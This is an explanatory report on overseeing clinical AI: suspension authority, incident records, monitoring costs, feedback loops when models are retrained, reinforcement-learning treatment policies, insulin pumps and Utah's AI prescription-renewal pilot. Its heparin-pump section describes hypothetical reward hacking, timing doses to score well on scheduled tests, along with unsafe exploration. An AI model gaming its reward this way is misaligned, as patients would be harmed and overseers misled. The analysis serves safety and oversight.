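Detecting a model's failure protects patients only if someone acts on it. At a conference in November 2026, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker asked, "Who has the authority?", and urged health systems to answer that question before they introduce a tool. According to Health Data Management's report of his talk, someone has to be able to override the system immediately, someone has to decide whether to suspend it across a unit, and someone has to decide when it is safe to bring back.

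A hospital should write down the triggers for these decisions before launch, when nobody is yet defending the purchase. These are invented examples for a sepsis alert:

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The score contradicts what staff see at the bedside | Disregard the score and treat the patient | The nurse or doctor with the patient |
| Lactate results stop reaching the model for an hour | Hide the scores in that unit and start manual checks | The nurse in charge of the shift |
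| The share of patients flagged halves or doubles within a week | Investigate within a day, and suspend the alert if nobody finds a harmless cause | The senior doctor on call |
| The alert catches 80 or fewer of the last 151 septic patients | Suspend the alert or change its threshold | The hospital's AI safety committee |

The nurse in charge should not need permission from the vendor or a monthly committee to suspend the system. She may sometimes suspend a system that was working, and patients will then lose some true warnings. That loss is small if the suspension lasts a few hours and staff know how to check for sepsis themselves. The hospital should make sure before launch that they do.

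Suspending an alert because of slow drift is a harder decision. An alert that catches 50% of septic patients instead of 60% may still be better than none, at least if nurses look for sepsis as carefully as they would without it. But nurses who relied on the alert when it caught more patients may keep relying on it, and the ward could then be worse off than if it had never had one. Instead of switching the alert off entirely, the hospital can sometimes lower the threshold or hide scores only for the affected patients. It should tell staff what has changed so they can adjust their own checks.

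Restoring the system should require more evidence than suspending it. Someone other than the person who bought the product should make the decision, after seeing an explanation of the fault, a test on stored patient records, and results from a few days of running the system without showing its output to clinicians. If nobody can explain the fault, a few good days are weak evidence, because the conditions that caused it may return.

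Switching off the alert does not help patients the model has already scored as low-risk, so someone also has to review the patients it scored while it was faulty. If lactate results were missing for three days, the hospital should list every patient scored in that time, start with those who are still inpatients, and have a nurse examine anyone whose low score depended on a value filled in for the missing result.

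Health Data Management suggests that drills and incident reviews can test whether the protocol works. A manager could tell a night shift that the lactate feed has failed and time how long staff take to find the person who may suspend the alert, hide the scores and begin manual checks. The drill could also reveal, before a real failure, that nobody answers the protocol's phone number at 3 a.m.

### What to keep and whom to tell after harm

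If the transplant patient with a score of 6 dies of sepsis, a record of the software's version and of what it displayed will not show whether the model misjudged correct data or received wrong data. The hospital should therefore also save:

- the threshold and settings in use that day;
- the inputs exactly as the model received them, including which values the software filled in;
- the action staff took, and what else they knew about the patient at the time.

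The inputs are the easiest to lose because patient records change. If a laboratory corrects a result the next day, the record will show the corrected figure. Anyone who reruns the model on that record may get a different score and wrongly conclude that the software originally displayed it. For a language model, the hospital should also keep the full instructions and any documents the model was given, because the same question can produce a different answer when asked again.

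The hospital has to save these records automatically, since nobody knows in advance which cases will matter. A sepsis model that takes 66 inputs and produces a score every 15 minutes uses about 6,300 input values per patient per day, which is a small amount of data for a hospital's computer systems. After an incident, the hospital should also ask the vendor to preserve its own logs before it installs an update.

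Hospitals can then report the incident to outside organizations such as ECRI, which has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. The network now also accepts reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools and AI-enabled devices, so it can cover chatbots and note-writing software. According to ECRI, its clinical and engineering staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. When they identify a risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI asks hospitals to keep using legally required reporting channels as well.

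Such a network still depends on someone suspecting the software. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how often AI harms patients. The share who were unsure is perhaps more useful, because their job is to know about errors. Staff may also not report the errors they notice. According to TechTarget, ECRI thinks complicated reporting systems and fear of blame both lead to underreporting.

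ECRI is also trying to measure performance directly. In December 2026, it announced a contract with the FDA to build a surveillance system for AI-enabled devices (ECRI, 2026). It plans to recruit a group of American hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from the devices they use, and publish the results on a website. It will also test some devices in its own laboratory. Hospitals now lack a way to see whether a device that has become worse for them has also become worse elsewhere, and this system would give them one.

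Schabacker had described the contract in November without giving its value or naming any hospitals. His remarks and the December announcement both come from ECRI, so the details need confirmation from the FDA. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months of data start after that, the full results can't arrive before spring 2028. The hospitals that volunteer will probably be better than average at monitoring, which could make the devices look safer than they are elsewhere. The project covers medical devices, so it may leave out the sepsis tools and other software that vendors sell without FDA review.

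### Who should pay for the monitoring

Monitoring one sepsis alert is manageable, but a large health system may run hundreds of models. Suppose it has 200, and doctors or trained reviewers check 100 records a month for each, at 15 minutes a record. That takes 5,000 hours a month, or about 31 full-time staff. Automated checks need less staff time but produce their own false alarms. If each model had ten automated checks a day, with a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitoring team would get 20 false alarms a day and would soon have the same alarm fatigue as nurses with a poor sepsis alert.

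The obvious response is to monitor the most dangerous models most closely. If 20 of the 200 can contribute to a death within hours, fully reviewing only those would take about three full-time staff. The rest could have automated checks and occasional sample reviews. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, wrote to the FDA about monitoring in December 2025 (AHA, 2025). 24x7 reports that it asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules, and address shortages of infrastructure and resources. Hospitals have an interest in lighter duties, but the staffing estimate supports their case for concentrating on higher-risk devices.

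Vendors are better placed to do some of this work because they know how their models are built, can watch the same version at many hospitals, and can spread the cost over all their customers. But they usually can't see which patients turned out to have sepsis, and they have a financial reason not to look hard for faults. American rules are also moving toward requiring less of vendors. Legal 500 reports that the federal rule that removes source attributes also ends record-software developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

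It would be fair for the vendor to build and pay for the checks on data feeds, inputs and outputs, and for the hospital to supply true outcomes for a random sample of patients. The hospital should keep the power to suspend the system, because its patients are the ones harmed if the system fails. The contract should require the vendor to warn every customer when one of them suspends the product or finds a serious fault. A hospital should count the cost of reviewing outcomes as part of the price of a high-risk model, and shouldn't buy the model if it can't afford the reviews, even by sharing them with other hospitals.

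Public funding could reduce the cost of monitoring for everyone. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a US government programme to develop tools for monitoring and maintaining clinical AI. The FDA is also researching ways to detect changed inputs, monitor outputs and find the causes of poor performance. Better tools would most help hospitals with few technical staff. Doctors will still have to establish which patients had the disease, and night-shift staff will still need to be able to turn the alert off.

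## Retraining a model on care that it has influenced

When monitoring shows that a model has become less accurate, the usual repair is to retrain it on recent records, and this often works. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. Over six years of records, its AUROC averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. This was a simulation, so no doctor acted on the predictions. On a real ward, staff treat patients differently because of a model's score, and the next version is trained on the results.

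A model's predictions can influence care and so change the outcomes they were meant to predict. Researchers call this performative prediction. It can make a forecast come true, which Challen and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prediction, or make a correct forecast look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If staff give those patients extra help and they stay at home, the prediction looks wrong because staff acted on it.

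### A forecast that comes true because doctors act on it

In an invented example, a model predicts that each of 100 cancer patients has a 5% chance of survival. With treatment, 40 of them would survive. Their doctors see the prediction and offer them all palliative care, which eases symptoms without attempting a cure, and 5 survive. The model looks perfectly calibrated because its prediction matched the survival rate, but 35 more patients would have survived with treatment.

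Monitoring accuracy can't reveal this, because it compares predictions with what happened, not with what would have happened under treatment. Retraining doesn't help either, because the new records contain 100 more patients with a 5% survival rate, so the next version will predict 5% again.

The model's 5% survival estimate could have come from two kinds of old records. If doctors used to treat such patients and 40% survived, the model was badly wrong from the start, and a silent trial would have shown it. After launch, new records don't reveal the error because doctors have stopped treating these patients. If the old records come from years when such patients received only palliative care, the estimate was accurate then, and it stays accurate as long as the model discourages doctors from trying a newer treatment.

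van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved a general version of this. If a model is calibrated on the old records and again after launch, then for every group of patients either treatment has stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to outcomes. Good calibration at both times therefore suggests that the model has achieved nothing, which is not how a hospital would normally read it.

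The AUROC can rise even when using the model leads to more deaths. van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and decides to restrict it to those the model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours live six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 live that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients are alive at six months, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

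Whether a rising AUROC is good news depends on whom the hospital treats and whom it treated before.

| Policy based on the model | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with the best prognosis | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
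| Treat patients with the best prognosis | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The proof behind this table covers a simple model with one yes-or-no input and assumes that nothing else about the patients changes. Real hospitals usually treated some patients and not others before introducing a model, so we can't tell from the table whether a given product is harmful. But the table is enough to rule out a policy of withdrawing any model whose AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor treatments and patients' outcomes instead, ideally by giving the model to randomly chosen care teams. In the cancer example, the number of survivors would fall from 40 to 5 if doctors had treated these patients before the model was introduced. If they hadn't, hospitals could detect the loss only by comparing the results with those of doctors who do treat such patients.

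Retraining can make a forecast worse as well as confirm it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so she doesn't get ECMO and dies. After five years of such exclusions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved since, but the hospital has no transplant patients on it to show this.

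### A sepsis alert that prevents the cases it predicts

Conversely, a good sepsis alert can look false in the records. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, patients count as septic only if their organ dysfunction score rises. If an alert prompts treatment early enough, the score may never rise, and the records will show a patient without sepsis.

On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the alert at the middle threshold flags 24 of the 30 patients who have sepsis or are about to develop it. Suppose early treatment prevents organ trouble in 12 of those 24.

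| | What happened | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 24 | 12 |
| False alerts | 97 | 109 |
| Missed cases | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 20% | 10% |

A hospital that judged the alert by its positive predictive value might switch it off because successful treatment had made its predictions look wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate.

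Real figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* reports that the PPV of a risk score used for more than five million American veterans fell by 4% between 2016 and 2021, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. It attributes the fall to drift, which may well be the main cause. But some of the veterans counted as false positives may have stayed well because the score brought them extra care, and the count doesn't distinguish them from veterans who were wrongly flagged.

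Retraining a model on records of care it has influenced teaches it to underestimate the risk of dangerous findings. For example, of 100 patients with a fast pulse and rising lactate, 40 might develop sepsis without an alert and 15 with one. The retrained model estimates the next such patient's risk at 15%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, no alert is sent, treatment starts later, and 40 in 100 develop sepsis again. The next version, retrained on those patients, estimates the risk at 40%, and the alerts resume. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this kind of retraining as "updating away useful signals".

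Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when a hospital keeps doing this. Each new prediction for the same kind of patient depends on the previous one:

new risk = h(old risk)

The function h slopes downwards, because a higher predicted risk prompts more treatment and so a lower observed risk. If the slope is −1 or steeper where the new and old risks are equal, the predictions end up alternating between two values. If staff respond more gently, the predictions can settle. Suppose the untreated risk is 40% and treatment reduces it in proportion to the score, so that h is 40% × (1 − old risk). Successive versions predict 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and approach 29%. That figure is correct only as long as staff keep responding to it. A nurse who takes it as the risk without treatment will be wrong, because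 that risk is still 40%.

These results assume that each version fits its data perfectly and learns only from the latest records. Mixing in older records would make the swings smaller. To get a rough idea of the damage with realistic data, researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan ran simulations using 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new model for predicting death, trained after a hospital had begun using a kidney-injury model, lost 8% to 15% without any retraining. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so one model can spoil the training data for another. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

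The researchers had to assume how doctors would respond, and the damage would be smaller in a hospital whose staff ignore most alerts. Field evidence on retraining after launch is scarce. Scotland's SPARRA score, which estimates nearly every resident's risk of emergency admission in the next year, is a partial example. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built a new version from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when family doctors could already see the old scores. The new version predicted admissions better, but it may underestimate the risk of patients who stayed out of hospital because their doctors acted on the old score.

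The Scottish researchers also found that a version trained once, on 2014 data, lost no significant accuracy over the next three years, so it is sometimes reasonable not to retrain a model.

### When practice changes overnight

If a regulator withdraws a drug, a model trained on old prescriptions will keep recommending it. Challen and colleagues call this reinforcing outmoded practice, and they point out that there may be no records to learn the alternative from. A hospital can respond in three ways, which work at different speeds.

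A hand-written rule can block a withdrawn drug within hours, but the model's next choice may still be a poor one. If doctors used to give that second drug mainly to patients with kidney disease, the records contain little evidence of how it works in everyone else. Suspending the model prevents it from recommending a poor substitute but also removes its advice about patients who never needed the withdrawn drug. Retraining has to wait until doctors have treated enough patients under the new practice. Even then, if the developer retrains a year after the change on the last five years of records, four-fifths of them will still reflect the old practice.

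The best response is probably to combine them. The hospital would immediately block the drug and send every patient for whom the model would have chosen it to a doctor who has the new guidance. The developer would later retrain the model without the outdated prescriptions. A new definition of a disease is easier to handle. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Developers could apply the new definition to old records that contain the necessary measurements and retrain without waiting for new patients.

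A model that learns continuously would pick up a new practice sooner. However, *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) warns that it could also pick up a dangerous pattern after launch, like the false link between asthma and low risk in pneumonia. It may also overwrite what it learned earlier, a fault called catastrophic forgetting. A silent trial before launch can't catch either problem.

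Language models have a similar weakness. Years of articles, textbooks and web pages may repeat a superseded guideline, while its replacement has been written about for only a few weeks. The old advice is also harder to block, because the model can word it in many ways, for example by naming a brand in one answer and a class of drugs in the next. A hospital can add the current guideline to the model's instructions, but should then test whether the model follows it, using perhaps 50 cases in which the old and new advice differ. If the model often gives the old advice, the hospital should stop staff from using it for that topic until the vendor has fixed it.

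Retraining a language model on hospital notes can also mean training it on the effects of earlier models, since another model may have drafted many of those notes. According to an editorial described by ACP Internist, language models collapse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. Hospitals could mark machine-drafted text so that developers can exclude it, but text that a doctor has partly rewritten would be hard to classify.

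### Collecting data that the model has not altered

To retrain a sepsis alert safely, a developer needs to know what would have happened to patients without it. The simplest aid is a log of alerts and staff responses, which a hospital needs anyway to investigate incidents. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes the simulation's lead researcher, Akhil Vaid, urging health systems to track everyone affected by a prediction. A developer can use the log to find records that the alert may have changed, but not to correct them. If the developer deletes the records of patients whom staff treated after an alert, the remaining flagged patients will be those whom staff thought well enough to leave alone, and the retrained model will again underestimate the risk. The log also doesn't show whether a doctor would have given the same antibiotics without the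 alert.

A hold-out set solves this by withholding the score from a random group of patients and retraining only on them. These patients can still have every treatment, but their doctors decide without the score. The ethical objection is that the hospital denies them a warning for the benefit of others, usually without asking them. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) conclude that hold-out sets may be acceptable for SPARRA, because a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They call using one for Epic's sepsis model "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", with or without consent, because the danger is immediate and the patients are too ill to consent freely.

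The counterargument is that giving every patient a score also harms people. If each retraining makes the model underestimate risk, every later patient gets a worse score, and the harm continues indefinitely. Chislett and colleagues accept this, and say that a hospital has to choose between never updating the model, updating it on records it has influenced, and updating it with a hold-out set, all of which raise ethical problems. Asking for volunteers partly answers the objection to withholding scores, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else.

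Their conclusion about sepsis depends on the alert helping patients. Most products have no trial showing that they do, and until one exists, a patient without an alert has not lost a proven benefit. The fairest time to withhold a score is therefore at launch. If a hospital tests the alert by introducing it ward by ward in random order, it also collects records of care that the alert has not influenced, without switching off an alert it knows is saving lives.

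A permanent hold-out set for sepsis is hard to defend once a trial has shown that an alert saves lives, and it would also provide little data. At a hospital with 100 encounters a day, 3.3% of them involving sepsis, withholding scores from a tenth of patients would yield about 120 septic cases a year, which is probably too few to retrain a model with 66 inputs. If the alert catches 60% of cases, about 72 of those patients would lose a warning.

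The alternative is to include treatment in the model, so that it estimates the outcome under each option instead of a single risk. The doctor in the cancer example would see 5% with palliative care and 40% with treatment. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that predicting outcomes this way can avoid the need for retraining under reasonable conditions. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) correct the bias by including the earlier model's use in the calculation.

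Such methods need good records of who received which treatment and why. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first, so a treatment can appear to cause deaths unless the records capture how ill each patient was. Balcarcel and colleagues would therefore prefer data from randomised trials. The methods also need data on patients who received each option. After the cancer model has sent everyone to palliative care, its records contain no treated patients, so the methods can't estimate the 40% from them.

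The easiest safeguard is to keep a test set from before launch and never train on it. Suppose the old model gave patients with a fast pulse and rising lactate a 40% risk of sepsis, which matches the test set, and the retrained model gives them 15%. The developer should then suspect that the alert has altered the training data. But the test set becomes more dated every year, and a real improvement in care could produce the same difference, so someone still has to find the cause.

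*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends planning how to return to the previous version after any update. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart-imaging AI, adds that developers should repeat every test they ran before the first launch. These tests should include a silent trial. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 models for predicting laboratory results whose AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on stored records. A silent trial of a retrained sepsis alert is harder to interpret because staff will still be responding to the old version. The new version may seem to raise a false alarm about a patient whom the old one has just helped to save.

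If the vendor and the regulator have agreed in advance on how the model may be changed, the hospital should ask the vendor which patients' records it will use for retraining, whether those patients' doctors could see the model's alert, and how the vendor will account for the treatment that followed.

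## Systems that choose or deliver treatment themselves

Staff who receive a sepsis alert still decide how to treat the patient. Other software chooses the drug or the dose, and some of it also delivers the dose. Errors by such software can reach a patient before anyone can notice them, so designers have to decide in advance what the system may do and what will stop it.

### How software learns a treatment policy

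A treatment policy is a rule that gives an action for every state a patient may be in. Software can learn one by reinforcement learning, which favours the actions that led to the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a typical version for sepsis. The state consists of the patient's demographics, blood results, vital signs and fluid balance. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward comes at the end of the patient's record and is positive if the patient survived.

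The software then has to work out how much each earlier dose contributed to that outcome. A common method, Q-learning, does so by working backwards:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × average of [highest Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is any immediate reward, and s′ is the state that follows. The factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and γ is 1, then Q is the patient's chance of survival, provided every later choice is the best one.

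Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system must choose between more fluid and a vasopressor for a patient with low blood pressure. After more fluid, half of such patients become stable, with a 90% chance of survival, and half develop fluid on the lungs, with a 50% chance of survival, so the value of fluid is 70%. After a vasopressor, 70% become stable and 30% stay as they were, with a 60% chance of survival, so its value is 81%. The learned policy therefore chooses the vasopressor. A real system has to estimate these numbers from records or by trying doses on patients.

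### How a heparin pump could go wrong

The heparin system that Challen and colleagues imagined keeps learning as it treats patients. Too little heparin allows clots to form and too much causes bleeding, so laboratories check patients' blood with a clotting test called aPTT. The system aims to keep the result in the target range as much of the time as possible.

The system is rewarded only when someone does the test, so it might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each one to get a good result. With a test every six hours, the patient could have perfect results and still be poorly protected for most of the day. This is reward hacking, and one defence is to do some tests at times the system can't predict.

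Unsafe exploration arises because a system can't find out whether a new dose is better without trying it. A simple learning program might choose at random 5% of the time, which harms nobody when the program is learning a game. If it made four dosing decisions a day for each of 100 patients, it would give 20 random doses a day, some of them possibly dangerous.

Challen and colleagues' third problem is negative side effects. A system could keep clotting under excellent control but manage the infusion so closely that it delays the patient's other medicines, which the reward doesn't take into account. Finally, there is the problem of unscalable oversight, where a system that is learning to treat an unfamiliar group of patients may need more blood tests than staff can supply.

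All four were hypothetical in medicine in 2019. Most researchers have since avoided the danger of experimenting on patients by learning policies from old records, but it is very hard to tell from those records whether a policy is good.

### Why old records can't show that a policy is better

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes as a proof of concept from Imperial College London. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that patients whose actual doses were closest to the system's recommendations had the best survival.

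A useless policy could pass the same test. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that doctors avoid vasopressors about 85% of the time. They mostly give them to patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low. A policy of never giving vasopressors would therefore match the treatment of the healthier patients, who would mostly survive, and deaths among the sickest would appear to result from their doctors departing from it.

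Researchers try to correct for this with importance sampling. They give each patient's course of treatment a weight, which is the product over all its decisions of:

probability that the new policy would choose this action ÷ probability that doctors would choose it

If the policy always chooses the same action in a given state, a single disagreement with the doctor reduces the patient's weight to zero and removes the patient from the estimate. As a hypothetical example, suppose the policy agrees with doctors on 70% of decisions and each decision is independent of the others. The two would agree throughout a ten-decision course of treatment in 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, of cases, leaving about 280 of 10,000 patients. If 20% of those patients died, the margin of error would be nearly 5 percentage points, too wide to detect most realistic improvements. Real decisions are not independent, since a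 doctor who agrees with the policy on one decision will often agree on the next, so more patients may remain.

*Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) used this type of weighting to compare a learned policy with clinicians at 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. It divided each stay into four-hour steps from arrival until 48 hours after sepsis began, so the 48 hours after onset alone contained 12 decisions. If the policy and the clinicians had a 70% chance of agreeing at each step, they would agree on all 12 decisions in 1.4% of cases.

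In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned that evaluations of this kind can rest on very few patients, and that a policy can be judged fairly only if the records contain the information doctors acted on. If a doctor gave more vasopressor because a patient looked grey, but nobody recorded the patient's colour, no weighting can correct for the omission. There is also the least evidence where the policy differs most from ordinary practice, yet a hospital would have little reason to adopt a policy that never differed. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023), Yu and Huang still described evaluation as a severe challenge, and suggested rewarding the policy for meeting treatment guidelines as well as for survival. This gives the software more frequent feedback, but it could learn to meet the added targets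 without helping the patient.

Few learned policies have been tested prospectively, with doctors using the policy to help treat new patients. Guangyu Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, reported in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023). Sixteen hospital patients received insulin doses that the software proposed, with doctors supervising. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severely low glucose. The test had no comparison group, and hospital patients' glucose often improves anyway because staff control their meals and adjust their insulin.

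*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the most prominent recent study in sepsis, is still based on patient records. Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used them to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule were less likely to die, after adjustment for how ill they were. That is a good reason to run a trial, and the rule suits one because it covers a single decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a September 2026 review, likewise recommends that developers of systems for choosing heart-rhythm drugs begin with a silent trial, then let doctors see the advice, and then run randomised trials.

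### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

Automated insulin delivery is much more advanced, and it developed mainly without reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. Too little insulin lets their glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood, while too much can cause a seizure or death within hours. In a closed-loop system, a glucose sensor sends the control program a reading every five minutes.

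Control-IQ, an insulin pump program from the American company Tandem, shows how engineers limit such systems. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, it raises the background rate of insulin, and if the prediction is below 70, it stops the flow. If the prediction is above 180, it can also give an extra dose at most once an hour. This dose is 60% of the calculated correction, up to a maximum of 6 units. If sensor readings stop for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the fixed rates that the patient and doctor set beforehand. This is safer than switching off, because a person without any insulin can become seriously ill within hours. The patient still enters meals into the pump, so the system is not fully automatic.

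Sue Brown, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues tested a closed-loop insulin system on 168 people in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). The closed-loop group's time in the target blood sugar range rose from 61% of the day to 71%. The control group, who used a sensor and a pump without closed-loop control, stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the closed loop added about 2.6 hours a day in range. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the closed loop developed ketoacidosis.

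Other parts of these systems have failed while the dosing program worked as intended. In 2024 the FDA reported that Tandem's iPhone app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. By mid-April there were 224 reported injuries and no deaths. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, and it reported 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Many people who wear these sensors decide their own doses. A closed loop that received the same false reading would cut the insulin, with no second sensor to check the reading against.

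Insulin pumps are the best place to look for the heparin pump's problems, because so many people use them every day. One of those problems, unscalable oversight, has appeared in a mild form. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), Rayhan Lal and colleagues followed users of Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. About a third stopped using the automatic mode, most often because of trouble with the sensor, which needed regular finger-prick tests. Newer designs need less input from users. The iLet pump is set up using the patient's weight, and the patient describes each meal only as usual, larger or smaller.

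In the iLet's own trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), average glucose improved, but severe lows occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 people per year, compared with 10.8 under standard care. This could be a side effect of the device, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Confirmed cases of reward hacking or unsafe exploration in patients are hard to find, most likely because commercial pumps don't run experiments and can't exceed limits that people have set. The lack of cases is reassuring about those pumps, but it is little evidence that a system free to experiment would be safe.

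### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic's AI system could renew prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that it would do so without physician involvement, for $4 a renewal. But doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

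Utah and Doctronic signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite its title. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months. Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days for any of 192 listed drugs, none of which are controlled substances. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent tests. The software compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database and passes the case to a doctor if anything conflicts.

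Under the original plan, doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month. The office has since tightened the plan. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before they can stop checking that group in advance, and the office has to approve the change. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause them too.

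In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of reviews. At the reported rates, 1,000 requests would produce the following.

| | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, because the doctor thought this overcautious |

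The rates come from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Without a doctor's check, the 65 renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy, though most may have been harmless. After about three months, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, and that nobody had reported a serious incident. An outside team had found ways to manipulate the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

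The 91% agreement rate behind the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, although the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a fall or a new rash, the reviewer might never learn of it and would agree with the AI's decision.

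Doctronic's protocol lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but gives no figure that it must reach. Later agreements do.

| Company | What the AI may do | First check | Needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew listed drugs | One doctor, before the pharmacy | 250 prescriptions per drug group and the office's approval |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | One doctor, before the pharmacy | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests |
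| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and start creams or gels | Two doctors, before the pharmacy | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

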